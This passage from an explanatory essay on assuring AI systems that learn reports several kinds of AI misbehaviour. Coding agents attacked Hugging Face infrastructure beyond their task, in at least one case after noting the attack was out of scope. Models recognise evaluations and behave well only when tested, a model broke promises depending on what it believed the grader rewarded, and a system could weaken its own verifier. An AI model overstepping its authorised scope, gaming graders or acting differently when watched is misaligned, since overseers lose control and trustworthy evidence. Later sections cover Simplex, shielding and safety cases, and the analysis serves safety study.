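OpenAI's statements partly support both readings. Its technical report describes the intrusion as a by-product of attempts to solve the tasks, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". One of the METR report's investigators published a personal account on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader of that account on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task.

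Another of OpenAI's training examples fits the literal reading well. An agent had to publish a post whose "updated" time matched a given value, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of parts of the computer that its designers had not meant it to touch and changed the time. It produced exactly the result it was asked for, and OpenAI mentions no instruction against this method.

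The literal reading fits the Hugging Face attack less well. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, although an earlier article in Fortune (2026) had said the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. The instructions had also restricted the method, so an agent that followed them literally would have stopped and reported failure.

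The agents were also doing more than maximising their own scores. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results could help only other agents, though many of them thought they had already spoiled their chances and so were often giving up little. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, and that habit may have carried over.

Researchers can test the two readings by changing the instructions. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses prompts that range from requesting hacking to forbidding it. A model that merely follows instructions should hack when told to and stop when forbidden. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes programming tasks that tell the model to stop if it finds tests that contradict the function's documented behaviour. If a model finds such a contradiction and still writes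 code to pass the tests, literal obedience can't explain its behaviour.

After the incident, OpenAI ran a model on ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software from its commercial coding product. In these preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. This supports the view that the original instructions were inadequate. However, a model that seeks a high score might respond in the same way if it took the new prompt to mean that staying within bounds would count towards the score.

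A stronger test keeps the instructions the same and changes only what the model believes the grader rewards. A model that follows instructions literally should behave the same way whatever it believes about the grader. The late version of o3 changed its behavior, so literal obedience is a poor explanation of its broken promises. Nobody has reported the same test on the research model from the Hugging Face incident.

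Another informative experiment would use tasks that the agent can solve as intended but could pass with less effort by cheating. The 93 per cent figure does not distinguish a score-seeking agent from an obedient one that cheats only as a last resort, because both could cheat when the intended route fails. If agents also cheated on tasks they could solve honestly, being unable to solve the task would not explain that cheating.

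The evidence is strong enough to conclude that the Hugging Face agents did not simply do as they were told. It does not show that they had one stable goal that they would pursue in other settings. METR did not investigate whether they would have behaved more harmfully in different circumstances.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Verifying what a system pursues means choosing between goals that may all explain its past behaviour. Bayes' rule shows which evidence helps:

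odds of goal A over goal B after a test = odds before × (probability of the observed behaviour under A ÷ probability under B)

On an ordinary CoinRun training level, an agent whose goal is to reach the coin behaves the same as one whose goal is to move right. The likelihood ratio is 1, so observing the agent there doesn't change the odds between the two goals. Moving the coin makes the two goals predict different behaviour, just as the permeable wall did for "move right" and "move to the wall". A few tests of this kind can provide more evidence about the agent's goal than any number of ordinary ones.

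Langosco and colleagues also used probabilities to define goal misgeneralisation. They asked whether a system's path is better predicted by assuming that it is pursuing some goal or that it follows fixed reactions without one. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, but only about 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation can therefore distinguish a capable system with the wrong goal from an incompetent one.

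The calculation, however, requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each. In the grid, every accessible square was a possible goal, but no such list exists for a delivery robot. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

Even a well-designed test may not distinguish between several possible motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some motives similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model might want a high reward for its own sake, or only because high-scoring models survive training and gain influence later. Both models would try hard to score well, but they might behave very differently once nobody was grading them.

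### When the system recognises the test

All these methods assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. Suppose engineers think there is a 20 per cent chance that the delivery robot secretly ranks a full battery above its deliveries, and that such a robot would give itself away in one test in ten. After 30 independent tests without a problem, the chance falls to about 1 per cent:

0.2 × 0.9³⁰ ÷ (0.2 × 0.9³⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.01

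Now suppose the robot recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in only one test in a hundred, and 30 clean tests lower the chance only from 20 per cent to about 16 per cent. If it recognises every test, the chance stays at 20 per cent however many tests the engineers run.

Current language models can recognise some tests. Højmark and colleagues quote a model that decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward this. Another treated a statement of the grader's preferences as a trap, which is one reason the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. According to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of alignment tests.

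Asking the model about its motives may not help. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that answered nearly any question touching on reward by speculating at length about what its questioners wanted it to think. Its answers could support almost any interpretation.

Testers therefore need to estimate how often a system recognises their tests, as well as how often it passes them. They can compare its behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use, or give it tasks that differ only in how much they resemble a test. If the robot waits beside its charger only on unobserved streets, the difference in its behaviour may be the only evidence that it has an unintended goal.

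## Hard cases, and whether a wider capability means more risk

The four learning capabilities are easy to tell apart in a delivery robot because its designers know where the machine ends, which functions it has and when its parameters change. These things are less clear in many current systems, some of which can also change how they learn.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a shop writes a prompt that puts the delivery note "ring twice" in group A and "beware of the dog" in group B, along with a few similar examples. The model then puts "the cat bites" in group B, though its parameters have not changed. In a new conversation without the examples, its groupings would be guesses.

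This case is hard to classify if learning means a lasting change, caused by experience, in what a system does with the same input. If the input is the whole prompt, the system hasn't changed, because the same prompt would have produced the same answer yesterday. If the input is only the latest note, the examples changed the answer, but the change lasted only until the conversation ended.

To fix the definition, engineers have to state what counts as the input and how long a change must last. A developer who wants to know whether old tests still describe the released model should count the whole prompt as input, and will conclude that the model has not learned. The shop should count only the latest note, because the examples are part of the system it has built. It then needs to test the model and examples together, and retest whenever it edits the examples.

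*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) compared learning from a prompt with learning that changes a model's parameters. A small model solved none of eight visual puzzles when given examples in its prompt. After brief training on variations of those examples, with training settings it had learned to choose, 72.5 per cent of its attempts succeeded. The comparison favoured training because the researchers had picked puzzles that training could solve. Still, it shows that a developer who tests a model only with prompts may miss what a little training would add.

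### Memory outside the model

An agent can also keep notes between tasks while its language model stays frozen. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that built such a memory for itself. Its job was to improve a program that predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers. One revision made the program accept 94 per cent of papers, with an accuracy of 52 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for an earlier version. The agent recorded that it had over-corrected, then told the program to reject borderline papers and noted a target rejection rate of 55 to 65 per cent.

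The boundary of the system is unclear here, because the agent learned even though the model did not. The simplest fix is to define the system as everything that persists between tasks and can affect what it does, including notes and saved programs. Every edit to the memory then counts as a change to the system.

Such an edit can produce any of the four capabilities. Adding "brake earlier for the pushchair at number 9" to a delivery robot's memory changes its performance, and adding "use the low-speed setting on frost" may widen its inputs. Instructions for opening a garden gate add a function, and "a full battery comes first" changes how the robot ranks outcomes. A log that records only the model's version number would not show any of these changes.

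### A fleet that shares updates

Suppose 500 delivery robots send their records to a server, which retrains one network and returns it to all of them every night. A robot in a warm town may then be able to brake on snow without ever having encountered it. Experience has changed this robot, but the experience came from other robots. The definition fits if we treat the whole fleet, including the server, as the learner and each robot as a copy.

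An update can be right for one place and wrong for another, which affects the evidence. The red strips, for example, are for pedestrians in one town and for cyclists in the next.

Second, a mistake reaches every robot at once. If each robot makes 20 deliveries a day and an update causes an accident in one in 1,000 deliveries, the fleet will have about ten accidents on the first day. A single robot with the same fault would have one about every 50 days, so its operators would have much more time to find the fault before a second accident.

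### A model without a list of functions

The definitions of a function and its input domain depend on someone being able to write both down. For a general-purpose language model, how a change is classified depends on how finely the developers divide the model's work into functions. GPT-4, for example, became worse at recognising prime numbers but better at linking facts. This was one mixed change in performance if the model's only function is "answer questions", but a decline in one function and an improvement in another if the two tasks are separate functions. If every kind of question is a separate function, users can discover new functions daily without any change to the model.

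The solution is to define functions separately for each use of the model. A shop might use the model to find the house number in an English delivery note of up to 200 words. For that use, a note in Polish is a wider input and drafting a reply is a new function. The shop can test the model against this definition, but the definition does not cover what the same model might do in other uses, so the developer still has to search for unlisted abilities.

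### Systems that change how they learn

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains, this includes the part that searches for proofs. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. For example, a new testing tool may help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another.

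Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with an archive containing one programming agent, which consists of ordinary code around a frozen language model. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
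3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the agents had better editing tools and had learned to try several solutions and choose the best. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon levelled off. This suggests that the agents had become better at improving agents as well as at programming. The evolved code also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the run. With it, the model solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks in one benchmark, up from 19 per cent with the original code.

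Zweiger and colleagues changed the model's parameters instead. Their model reads a passage, writes statements that follow from it and trains on them. It then answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the statements that most improved its answers. Training on the passage alone raised accuracy only from 32.7 to 33.5 per cent. Training on the model's own statements raised it to 39.7 per cent before reinforcement learning and 47.0 per cent after. But when the model learned a series of passages, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

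The Darwin Gödel Machine has several successors. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) credits one of them, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, with tackling a mismatch between how well an agent scores and how much it can still improve. The machine does this by choosing parents based on the results of all their descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes another successor, Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task.

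*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gives agents better evidence about what to fix. Its predecessors looked at one failed attempt at a time, whereas this system compares failures on different tasks. Suppose a failed task depends on five parts of the agent's code, one of which is faulty. A random guess finds the fault one time in five. If the same fault also causes a second task to fail, and that task uses only two of the five parts, a guess between those two is right half the time. The system also compares different agents' attempts at the same task.

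In *Hyperagents*, the procedure that proposes improvements is itself open to change:

| System | What it changes | Reported gain | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | From 20.0 to 50.0% on SWE-bench (repairing existing software) and from 14.2 to 30.7% on Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages) | The language model, the tests, the archive and the choice of parents |
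| Self-adapting language model | Its parameters, using training data it writes | From 32.7 to 47.0% on questions about a passage it can no longer see | The questions and answers, the reward and the training method |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Its own code, using comparisons between attempts | From 50.8 to 93.3% on Polyglot | The language model, the tests and the rules for choosing comparisons |
| Hyperagents | Its own code, including the improvement procedure | From 0 to 71% on predicting paper acceptance | The language model, the tasks, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |

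The gains cannot be compared between rows because the systems used different models and tasks. The zero for hyperagents is also misleading, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format and part of the gain came from fixing the format.

*Hyperagents* tests more directly whether a system has learned to improve, by transferring agents that had evolved on paper review and on designing rewards for a simulated robot to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The median score after 50 rounds was still 0 with the original improvement procedure, but 0.62 with the evolved procedure and the original grading program. It was only 0.10 with the evolved program and the original procedure, so the evolved procedure accounted for nearly all the benefit.

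The benefit may be only a head start. When the procedure could keep changing for 200 rounds, agents with an evolved starting point reached 0.64 and those without one reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

### Whether this is a fifth capability

Learning to learn fits within the four capabilities, even though it affects all future changes, because an improvement procedure is itself a function. It takes an agent and its test results as input and produces a new agent, and the specification is that the new agent should score higher. When the procedure produces better agents from the same kind of input, its performance has improved, which is the first capability. When it also works for mathematics grading, its input domain has widened.

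This description works only while the standard for improvement stays the same. In all four systems in the table, people set fixed tests. By contrast, *Human-Inspired Continuous Learning of Internal Reasoning Processes* (Su, 2026) proposes a framework in which a system could replace its built-in modules with learned ones, including the module that verifies its changes. Su's safeguards are tests under controlled conditions, a way to return to a stable state, and a language model's assessment that the replacement is reliable. The experiment cut the average running time of a sensor-fault detector by 23.9 per cent, but it provides little evidence about whether those safeguards would work.

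A system that can replace its verifier can get more changes approved by lowering the standard they must meet. Lowering the standard resembles a new outcome more than better performance.

So the four capabilities are enough, but engineers have to apply them twice, once to what the system does and once to how it learns. A new learning procedure may leave current behaviour unchanged. For example, the old and new versions of a self-landing aircraft might handle every recorded landing identically. But if the old procedure could change at most 2 per cent of landings per update and the new one has no such limit, any safety claim that relied on the limit has already failed.

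### The argument that risk rises with capability

The order of the four capabilities, from better performance to new outcomes, suggests an order of risk. The argument has four premises:

1. Each capability undermines evidence that is harder to replace than the evidence undermined by the one before.
2. The harder the evidence is to replace, the more likely engineers are to miss a dangerous change.
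3. Each capability lets a system cause more kinds of harm than the one before.
4. Risk is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity.

The first premise is generally true. Engineers can repeat a braking test more easily than they can identify a system's goal. But there are exceptions. A few hundred trials might be enough to show whether a robot opens one type of door safely, while engineers have struggled for decades to certify adaptive flight control, which involves only better performance. The second premise is plausible if engineers put equal effort into each case.

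The third premise is the weakest, because the harm a system can do depends on what it controls. Suppose a driverless lorry is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour). It takes half a second to react and then slows at 6 metres per second squared, so it stops within 64.6 metres. If it learns to slow at 5.5 metres per second squared instead, to give a smoother ride, it needs 69.3 metres. With a person standing 65 metres ahead, the lorry would have stopped just in time before the change, but now it hits them at about 25 kilometres per hour. A change of about 8 per cent in the braking rate could therefore be fatal. In the X-15 crash, too, an adaptive controller with a fixed purpose contributed to a pilot's death.

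At the other extreme, the MAGELLAN agent chose its practice goals in a text game, where bad choices could at worst waste computing time. An agent that invented its own goals in the same game would be no more dangerous, as long as it stayed there.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar point about much larger catastrophes. They argue that more capable AI is not necessarily more dangerous, because risk also depends on a system's autonomy, its access to the outside world, how long it can keep operating, and the safeguards around it. They add that even limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions. Their analysis is conceptual and does not measure how much each factor matters.

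A defender of the argument could reply that confinement may fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A system with more functions has more ways to escape, and one with unintended goals may have more reason to try. Capability and access are therefore not fully independent, and the claim that a system acts only in a simulation needs its own evidence.

A narrower version of the argument holds. If two systems have the same powers, surroundings and safeguards, the one that can change its functions or outcomes is usually harder to assure than the one that can change only its performance. The order of capabilities is therefore a better guide to uncertainty than to harm, and it cannot be used to rank systems as different as a lorry and an agent in a game.

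### Classifying changes by their effect on the safety case

*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) classifies changes by their effect on the safety case, regardless of what the system has learned. In its example, a water heater's controller sets the heating power, and a second component adjusts the controller's gains so that the water reaches a newly raised target temperature within 60 seconds. The hazard is water leaving the heater at more than 90 °C for more than 2 seconds.

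*Type 0* changes do not affect any safety-critical function. Suppose an independent monitor shuts a valve and cuts the power within 2 seconds if the water gets too hot. The gains can then change freely, provided the safety case shows that the monitor is reliable and that the changes cannot interfere with it.

*Type I* changes do affect safety, but engineers have shown before release that every permitted setting is safe in all the conditions the heater may meet. The safety case therefore does not change during use, whether the heater has ten approved sets of gains or infinitely many, with a proof that covers the whole range.

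In *Type II*, engineers also approve every setting in advance, but some are safe only under certain conditions. The heater starts with a cautious setting and records its water supply for a long period. If the water has always been fast-flowing and colder than 2 °C, the heater can switch to a more aggressive setting that is safe only for such water. It then adds this restriction, and the evidence that the supply meets it, to its safety case. The safety case must also show that a warmer supply is very unlikely or that the heater can deal with one safely.

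Diemert and Weber require each Type II change to tighten the restrictions. Read literally, this rule would stop the heater from returning to its cautious setting in spring, because the return would loosen the restrictions again. They presumably did not intend this, but the rule needs an exception.

In *Type III*, nobody can list the possible settings in advance. The controller is now a neural network, and the heater generates new versions of it during use. The heater tests each version in a set of simulations and installs only those that pass. It then tracks warning signs, such as how long the water stays within 5 per cent of the limit (above 85.5 °C). If that time exceeds 60 seconds in an hour, the heater resets the controller. The safety case now depends partly on evidence that the heater produces about itself, and the simulations may miss a dangerous situation.

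These types do not correspond to the four capabilities. A robot that learns to reprioritize ten approved errands may have changed its ranking of outcomes, but it is Type I if engineers have shown that every order is safe. A robot that freely retrains its braking network is Type III, even though only its performance changes. The agent in the text game is Type 0 as long as it stays confined.

### Whether the use of learning matters

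Diemert and Weber call learning "orthogonal" to their types, meaning that whether a system learns does not determine its type. A heater that uses learning to generate new neural networks is Type III, while one that uses it only to choose among ten approved settings is Type I. They argue that learning cannot make the second heater unsafe, though a poor choice may make it slow.

Diemert and Weber are right that learning is not one of their criteria, but they acknowledge that using it can affect the type. Learning is useful largely because it finds settings that nobody listed, and a change to such a setting is Type III unless a monitor or a proof covers it.

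In their Type I example, switching between settings can also cause a hazard, even if each of the ten settings is safe. Suppose the water is at 80 °C and every switch causes a burst of heat that adds 6 degrees for ten seconds. One switch takes the water to 86 °C, which is safe. A second switch five seconds later takes it to 92 °C for five seconds, which is hazardous. A learning component that keeps looking for the best setting might switch this often. Diemert and Weber require the safety case to show that making a change is safe, but it has to show this for every sequence of changes the learner could make. A minimum wait between switches would solve the problem here.

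The scheme has had little testing. Diemert and Weber illustrate it only with the heater and say that it may lack some types. The scheme also takes the list of hazards as given. Suppose the heater learns to save power by letting the water stand lukewarm overnight, when dangerous bacteria can grow in it. The monitor still works perfectly, so the change counts as Type 0 for the overheating hazard. Before assigning a type, engineers need to ask whether the system has gained a function or outcome that creates a hazard missing from their list.

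## Keeping a system assured while it learns

The water heater could change its gains freely because a separate monitor shut the valve when the water got too hot. Engineers use the same idea in more demanding systems, where a fixed component limits what a learned one can do. They can also renew the evidence about a system as it changes, by retesting it or checking its safety case against what happens in use. How much each method helps depends on which of the four learning capabilities the system has.

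### Simplex

Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, outlines an arrangement called Simplex, which he credits to the computer scientist Lui Sha. It combines a learned controller that nobody has certified with a simpler one that somebody has:

1. Engineers build the simple controller and verify it. For a warehouse robot, it might do nothing except brake to a halt.
2. They work out the states from which this controller can still keep the system safe. These states form the *protection envelope*.
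3. The learned controller runs the system inside the envelope, and training may change it in any way.
4. Many times a second, a monitor checks how close the system is to the edge of the envelope.
5. Before the system crosses the edge, the monitor disconnects the learned controller and puts the simple one in charge.

On an aircraft, the monitor can calculate a Lyapunov function, which stability proofs use to combine all the system's errors into a single number. Engineers prove that the certified controller never lets this number increase, and they choose a limit below which every state is safe. If the certified controller takes over while the number is below the limit, the number stays below it and the aircraft remains safe. Rushby compares the limit to a guardrail.

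The reasoning is similar to the earlier proof for a filter that blocks forbidden actions. That proof required every permitted state to have at least one permitted action, and in Simplex the certified controller provides that action.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives at up to 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The brakes take effect 0.2 seconds after an obstacle comes within the monitor's limit, and this delay includes the wait for the monitor's next check.

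stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) = 2 × 0.2 + 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1.4 metres

A monitor applies the robot's brakes when a stationary obstacle is 1.4 metres away, so the robot stops in time whether its learned controller has found a faster route or become worse at recognising racks. The engineers need to verify only the brakes, the distance sensor, the monitor and the switch between controllers.

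Suppose the robot learns to carry a load that halves its braking rate to 1 metre per second squared. It now needs 0.4 + 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2.4 metres to stop, but the monitor still acts at 1.4 metres, so the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second. The monitor's software worked as specified, but the specification assumed the old braking rate.

Simplex therefore works best for learning that improves performance, because it makes most changes to the learned controller harmless. It covers wider inputs only if the monitor's assumptions hold in the new conditions, and a wet floor or a heavy load could break them. It works whatever outcome the robot pursues, but protects only against the hazards that the monitor checks. A robot that learns to open doors could still trap somebody's fingers while staying well inside the safety envelope.

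The arrangement also fails when the certified controller can't handle the conditions. Engineers wanted adaptive flight control largely for damaged aircraft, which a conventional controller may be unable to fly. Rushby notes that the guardrail must then be removed, and concludes that engineers would need to verify the adaptive controller after all. One approach he mentions is to keep the adaptation small enough for the conventional part of the controller to guarantee stability, though this also limits how much damage the controller can handle.

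### Shielding

Simplex replaces the learned controller whenever the system nears the edge of its envelope. *Shielding* intervenes less, blocking individual actions that would break a formal rule and letting the learned controller choose among the others.

To build the shield, engineers write the rule in a logical language that a computer can check. They build a simplified model that lists the system's states, the actions available in each, and every state each action could lead to. A program marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks each state in which every action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

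Suppose the rule is that the warehouse robot must never stop with a flat battery in an aisle, where it would block the forklifts. Crossing an aisle uses 10 percentage points of charge, and standing still also slowly drains the battery. The robot is three aisles from its charger with 45 per cent charge when the learned controller selects a move one aisle further away. The move would leave 35 per cent, but the return trip would need 40. The shield blocks the move because, although the battery would last for three more aisles, no later action could get the robot back to its charger. With 55 per cent charge, the shield would allow the move, because the robot would have 45 per cent left for the return trip.

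A shield can also protect a robot while it is still learning by trial and error. The Safety Critical Systems Club lists formal constraints on exploration among the ways to keep reinforcement learning within acceptable limits. It also suggests making the system ask for help and training it to give more weight to risk. But a robot that trains with a shield has little need to learn how to manage its battery, so it may lack that skill if engineers later remove the shield.

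Like a Simplex monitor, a shield covers changes in performance and in the outcomes a system pursues, within the limits of its rules. It can also block some new functions. If the model allows no arm movements while the robot is driving, the robot can't use a habit of driving with its arm out. This prevents the function instead of making it safe, and anyone who wants the robot to push gates open will have to change the rule. The shield also depends on the accuracy of its model. If a heavy load raises the charge needed to cross an aisle to 15 percentage points, a robot with 55 per cent charge that goes out to the fourth aisle will have 40 per cent left and need 60 to return.

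### Licences based on an independent standard

A monitor or shield checks a few prohibitions. Tate and colleagues propose a broader scheme, in which an authority licenses a learning system much as it licenses a human driver. The licence specifies what the system may do, in which environments, and how people will work with it.

The evidence comes partly from what Tate and colleagues call a *normative oracle*, an independent model of correct behaviour. It consists of a standard, a way to compare behaviour with that standard, and a score. Developers derive it from what users require, not from the system's design, so a design mistake won't necessarily be repeated in the oracle. The oracle doesn't have to specify the best action in advance. For example, it is easy to see that a robot is stuck, even though choosing a good path over rough ground is difficult. An oracle can be a program or a human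 expert.

The first licence can be narrow. The reconnaissance drone described earlier began with light winds over flat terrain. Tate and colleagues also suggest licensing modes of control separately, so an authority might license a robot to work under close human control before licensing it to work alone. If the system is useful enough under the narrow licence to justify putting it into service, its record in service becomes evidence for a wider licence.

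After the system learns something, developers retest its dependability to renew the licence. The new licence may be wider, narrower or just different. If it is narrower, developers may be able to reset the system to its original state instead. The tests can follow a timetable or respond to events. A timetable alone leaves gaps, because a fault that appears the day after a monthly test can remain for four weeks. Tate and colleagues therefore suggest that a growing mismatch between a system's decisions and its oracles could trigger a recall.

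Suppose that the warehouse robot's oracle flagged 1 per cent of its decisions when the robot was licensed. A month later, it flags 25 decisions out of 1,000. If the true rate were still 1 per cent and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least 25 flags would be less than one in 20,000, so the robot has almost certainly changed or met different conditions. It may even have found a better way to work than the oracle's authors imagined, and somebody has to examine the 25 cases to find out.

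The oracle must also remain independent. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787's ADS-B equipment, which broadcasts an aircraft's position. During development, an oracle checked whether packets of transponder data were aligned. The developers then built this check into the software that handled misaligned packets, but did not set a new standard for that software or monitor it in tests. As a result, they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long recovery took. Developers of a learning system could likewise miss its deterioration if they turned every external check into an internal correction.

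Licensing covers more of the four capabilities than a monitor does. Repeated tests can detect changes in performance, and the licence conditions can record wider inputs. A new function falls outside the licence until someone writes an oracle for it and widens the licence. The scheme can reveal a new outcome only if it changes a score. For example, an oracle that scores deliveries will give a low score to a robot that waits beside its charger all day.

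Writing the standard is the hard part. Tate and colleagues found that requirements are seldom complete and precise enough to generate oracles automatically, and concluded in 2016 that testing methods could not yet support the use of autonomous systems that learn. Their licence is an engineering proposal, separate from the legal rules on approving planned changes.

### Safety cases that change during use

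A system may break an assumption between tests. In 2009, Rushby, in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, proposed using the safety case itself to decide what to watch. Part of a safety case can take the form of a theorem:

*A₁*, …, *Aₙ*, *S* ⊢ *C*

This means that if the assumptions *A₁* to *Aₙ* are true, the design *S* guarantees the claim *C*. For the warehouse robot, *C* might be that it stops before reaching a stationary obstacle, and one assumption would be that it brakes at 2 metres per second squared or more. If the robot can measure its braking, it can check that assumption whenever it stops.

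Engineers can monitor only the assumptions they have noticed, so Rushby used an automated tool to search for missing ones. His example was a pair of computers that calculate the same command, with a checker that raises an alarm if they disagree. The tool looked for cases in which the pair sent a wrong command without an alarm. It found that the safety claim needed three assumptions:

- When both computers are faulty, their outputs differ.
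- When the computers receive different inputs, their outputs differ.
- When the computers receive the same input, that input is correct.

The third is easy to overlook. If the component that distributes the sensor readings gives both computers the same wrong number, their commands will match but be wrong. A learned controller and its monitor have the same weakness if they share a distance sensor.

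Rushby wanted such monitors mainly for aircraft that use adaptive control only in an emergency. The monitor would switch to the adaptive controller when conditions violated the assumptions behind the conventional one. This reverses Simplex, where the monitor switches from the learned controller to the conventional one. A regulator might tolerate an unproven controller on an aircraft that would otherwise crash, but would worry a great deal about the monitor switching to it by mistake.

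For this reason, Rushby argued that engineers should aim for a monitor that is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail. Suppose one component handles 999 of every 1,000 demands correctly, and engineers are 99.9 per cent sure that a second, independent safeguard is perfect. In a suitable design, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But when a monitor can trigger different behaviour, as this one does, its perfection matters most, because a false alarm can be dangerous even if nothing else is wrong.

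Rushby's *Runtime Certification* suggests carrying out part of certification while the system is running. Researchers have since built tools for this. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Schneider et al., shows how to convert safety models made during design into models that a system can use in operation. It demonstrates the method on platooning, in which vehicles drive in a coordinated convoy.

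A simple version for the warehouse robot might contain two conditional claims. If the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared or more, it can drive at 2 metres per second. If it brakes at only 1 metre per second squared, it must stay below about 1.48 metres per second to stop within the same 1.4 metres. When the load reduces its braking, the robot switches to the second claim and slows down. Engineers have checked both claims in advance, so the robot selects part of its existing safety case and doesn't need a new one.

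Some changes require people to revise the assurance case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes online monitoring, which checks a learned component against its safety requirements during use, from offline monitoring, which checks whether those requirements are still suitable. One of its examples is a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Its use revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed, in which the system correctly classifies a sample as cancerous but marks too little of the tissue. A monitor that checked only the classification would have found nothing wrong. The discovery led to a review of the hazard analysis.

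Updated safety cases work well when a change in performance or inputs breaks a measurable assumption. For a new function, engineers need to add new claims and hazards to the case. A new outcome may break an assumption that nobody wrote down, such as that a delivery robot acts to deliver goods, and ordinary sensors don't measure whether that assumption still holds.

### What AMLAS asks for

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), sets out one of the most detailed methods for building a safety case for a learned component. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety case, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, in that order. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, counts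 34 pieces of evidence in the full process.

AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning that finishes before release. According to Paterson and colleagues, the deployment stage must be repeated for every update. In this stage, developers list the assumptions about the system's hardware, software and surroundings, check that these still hold, and test the updated component in the whole system. Even a change that involves no learning can require repeated testing. For example, developers often store a network's parameters less precisely so that it fits on a small computer, and they then have to repeat the verification tests on that computer.

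This approach can handle better performance and wider inputs if the developers release each change as an update. If they add a new function, they have to return to the first stage, because the function may create new hazards. AMLAS is much less useful for a system that learns in operation. Paterson and colleagues plan to extend it to continuous assurance, and one of the open questions they list is how monitoring can keep the requirements and verification evidence valid over a system's life.

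*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, with a delivery vehicle as its example. It points out that the stages become harder to separate. In supervised learning, engineers can examine the data before they train the network, but in reinforcement learning the reward affects where the vehicle goes and therefore what data it collects. If engineers change the reward during the training stage, they may also have to repeat their work on the data. The paper leaves a demonstration on a physical robot to future work.

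### What the Safety Critical Systems Club asks for

The Safety Critical Systems Club's 2022 guidance deals with adaptation more directly and sets two objectives for systems that change after release. No inappropriate or unauthorised adaptation should occur, and the system should behave appropriately before, during and after each adaptation.

For the first objective, the Club suggests defining a set of situations and a minimum performance in each, and accepting an update only if it meets all the minimums. This resembles safe policy improvement, but compares the new version with fixed standards instead of the old policy. The Club acknowledges that such a set will mostly protect performance in common situations. If an update helps in common situations but could do harm in rare ones, the Club expects a structured argument that the balance is right. Developers should also consider the people who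 use the system, because ten small updates can together make an operator's training obsolete, even though each may be easy to get used to.

The second objective concerns the update process, which most of the other methods do not cover. An update takes time and may fail halfway through. One solution is to run two copies of the component, so that one can keep working while the other changes. Alternatively, a car might accept updates only when it is parked with the engine off and nobody inside. If the update fails, the car can return to the last version that worked. But that version may contain the fault the update was meant to fix, so the Club adds that every system should have a safe state it can stay in for a long time.

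The Club is less convincing on learning in operation. It argues that an adaptation of this kind cannot be unauthorised, because engineers approved the learning mechanism before release. But approving the mechanism does not authorise every change made through it. The people who sent poisoned e-mails to the spam filter used its approved learning mechanism to change its behaviour without anyone's permission.

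The Club said in 2022 that its objectives had not yet been proven in use. In 2024 it published a newer edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4*, written by the working group SASWG.

### A trial with a grasping robot

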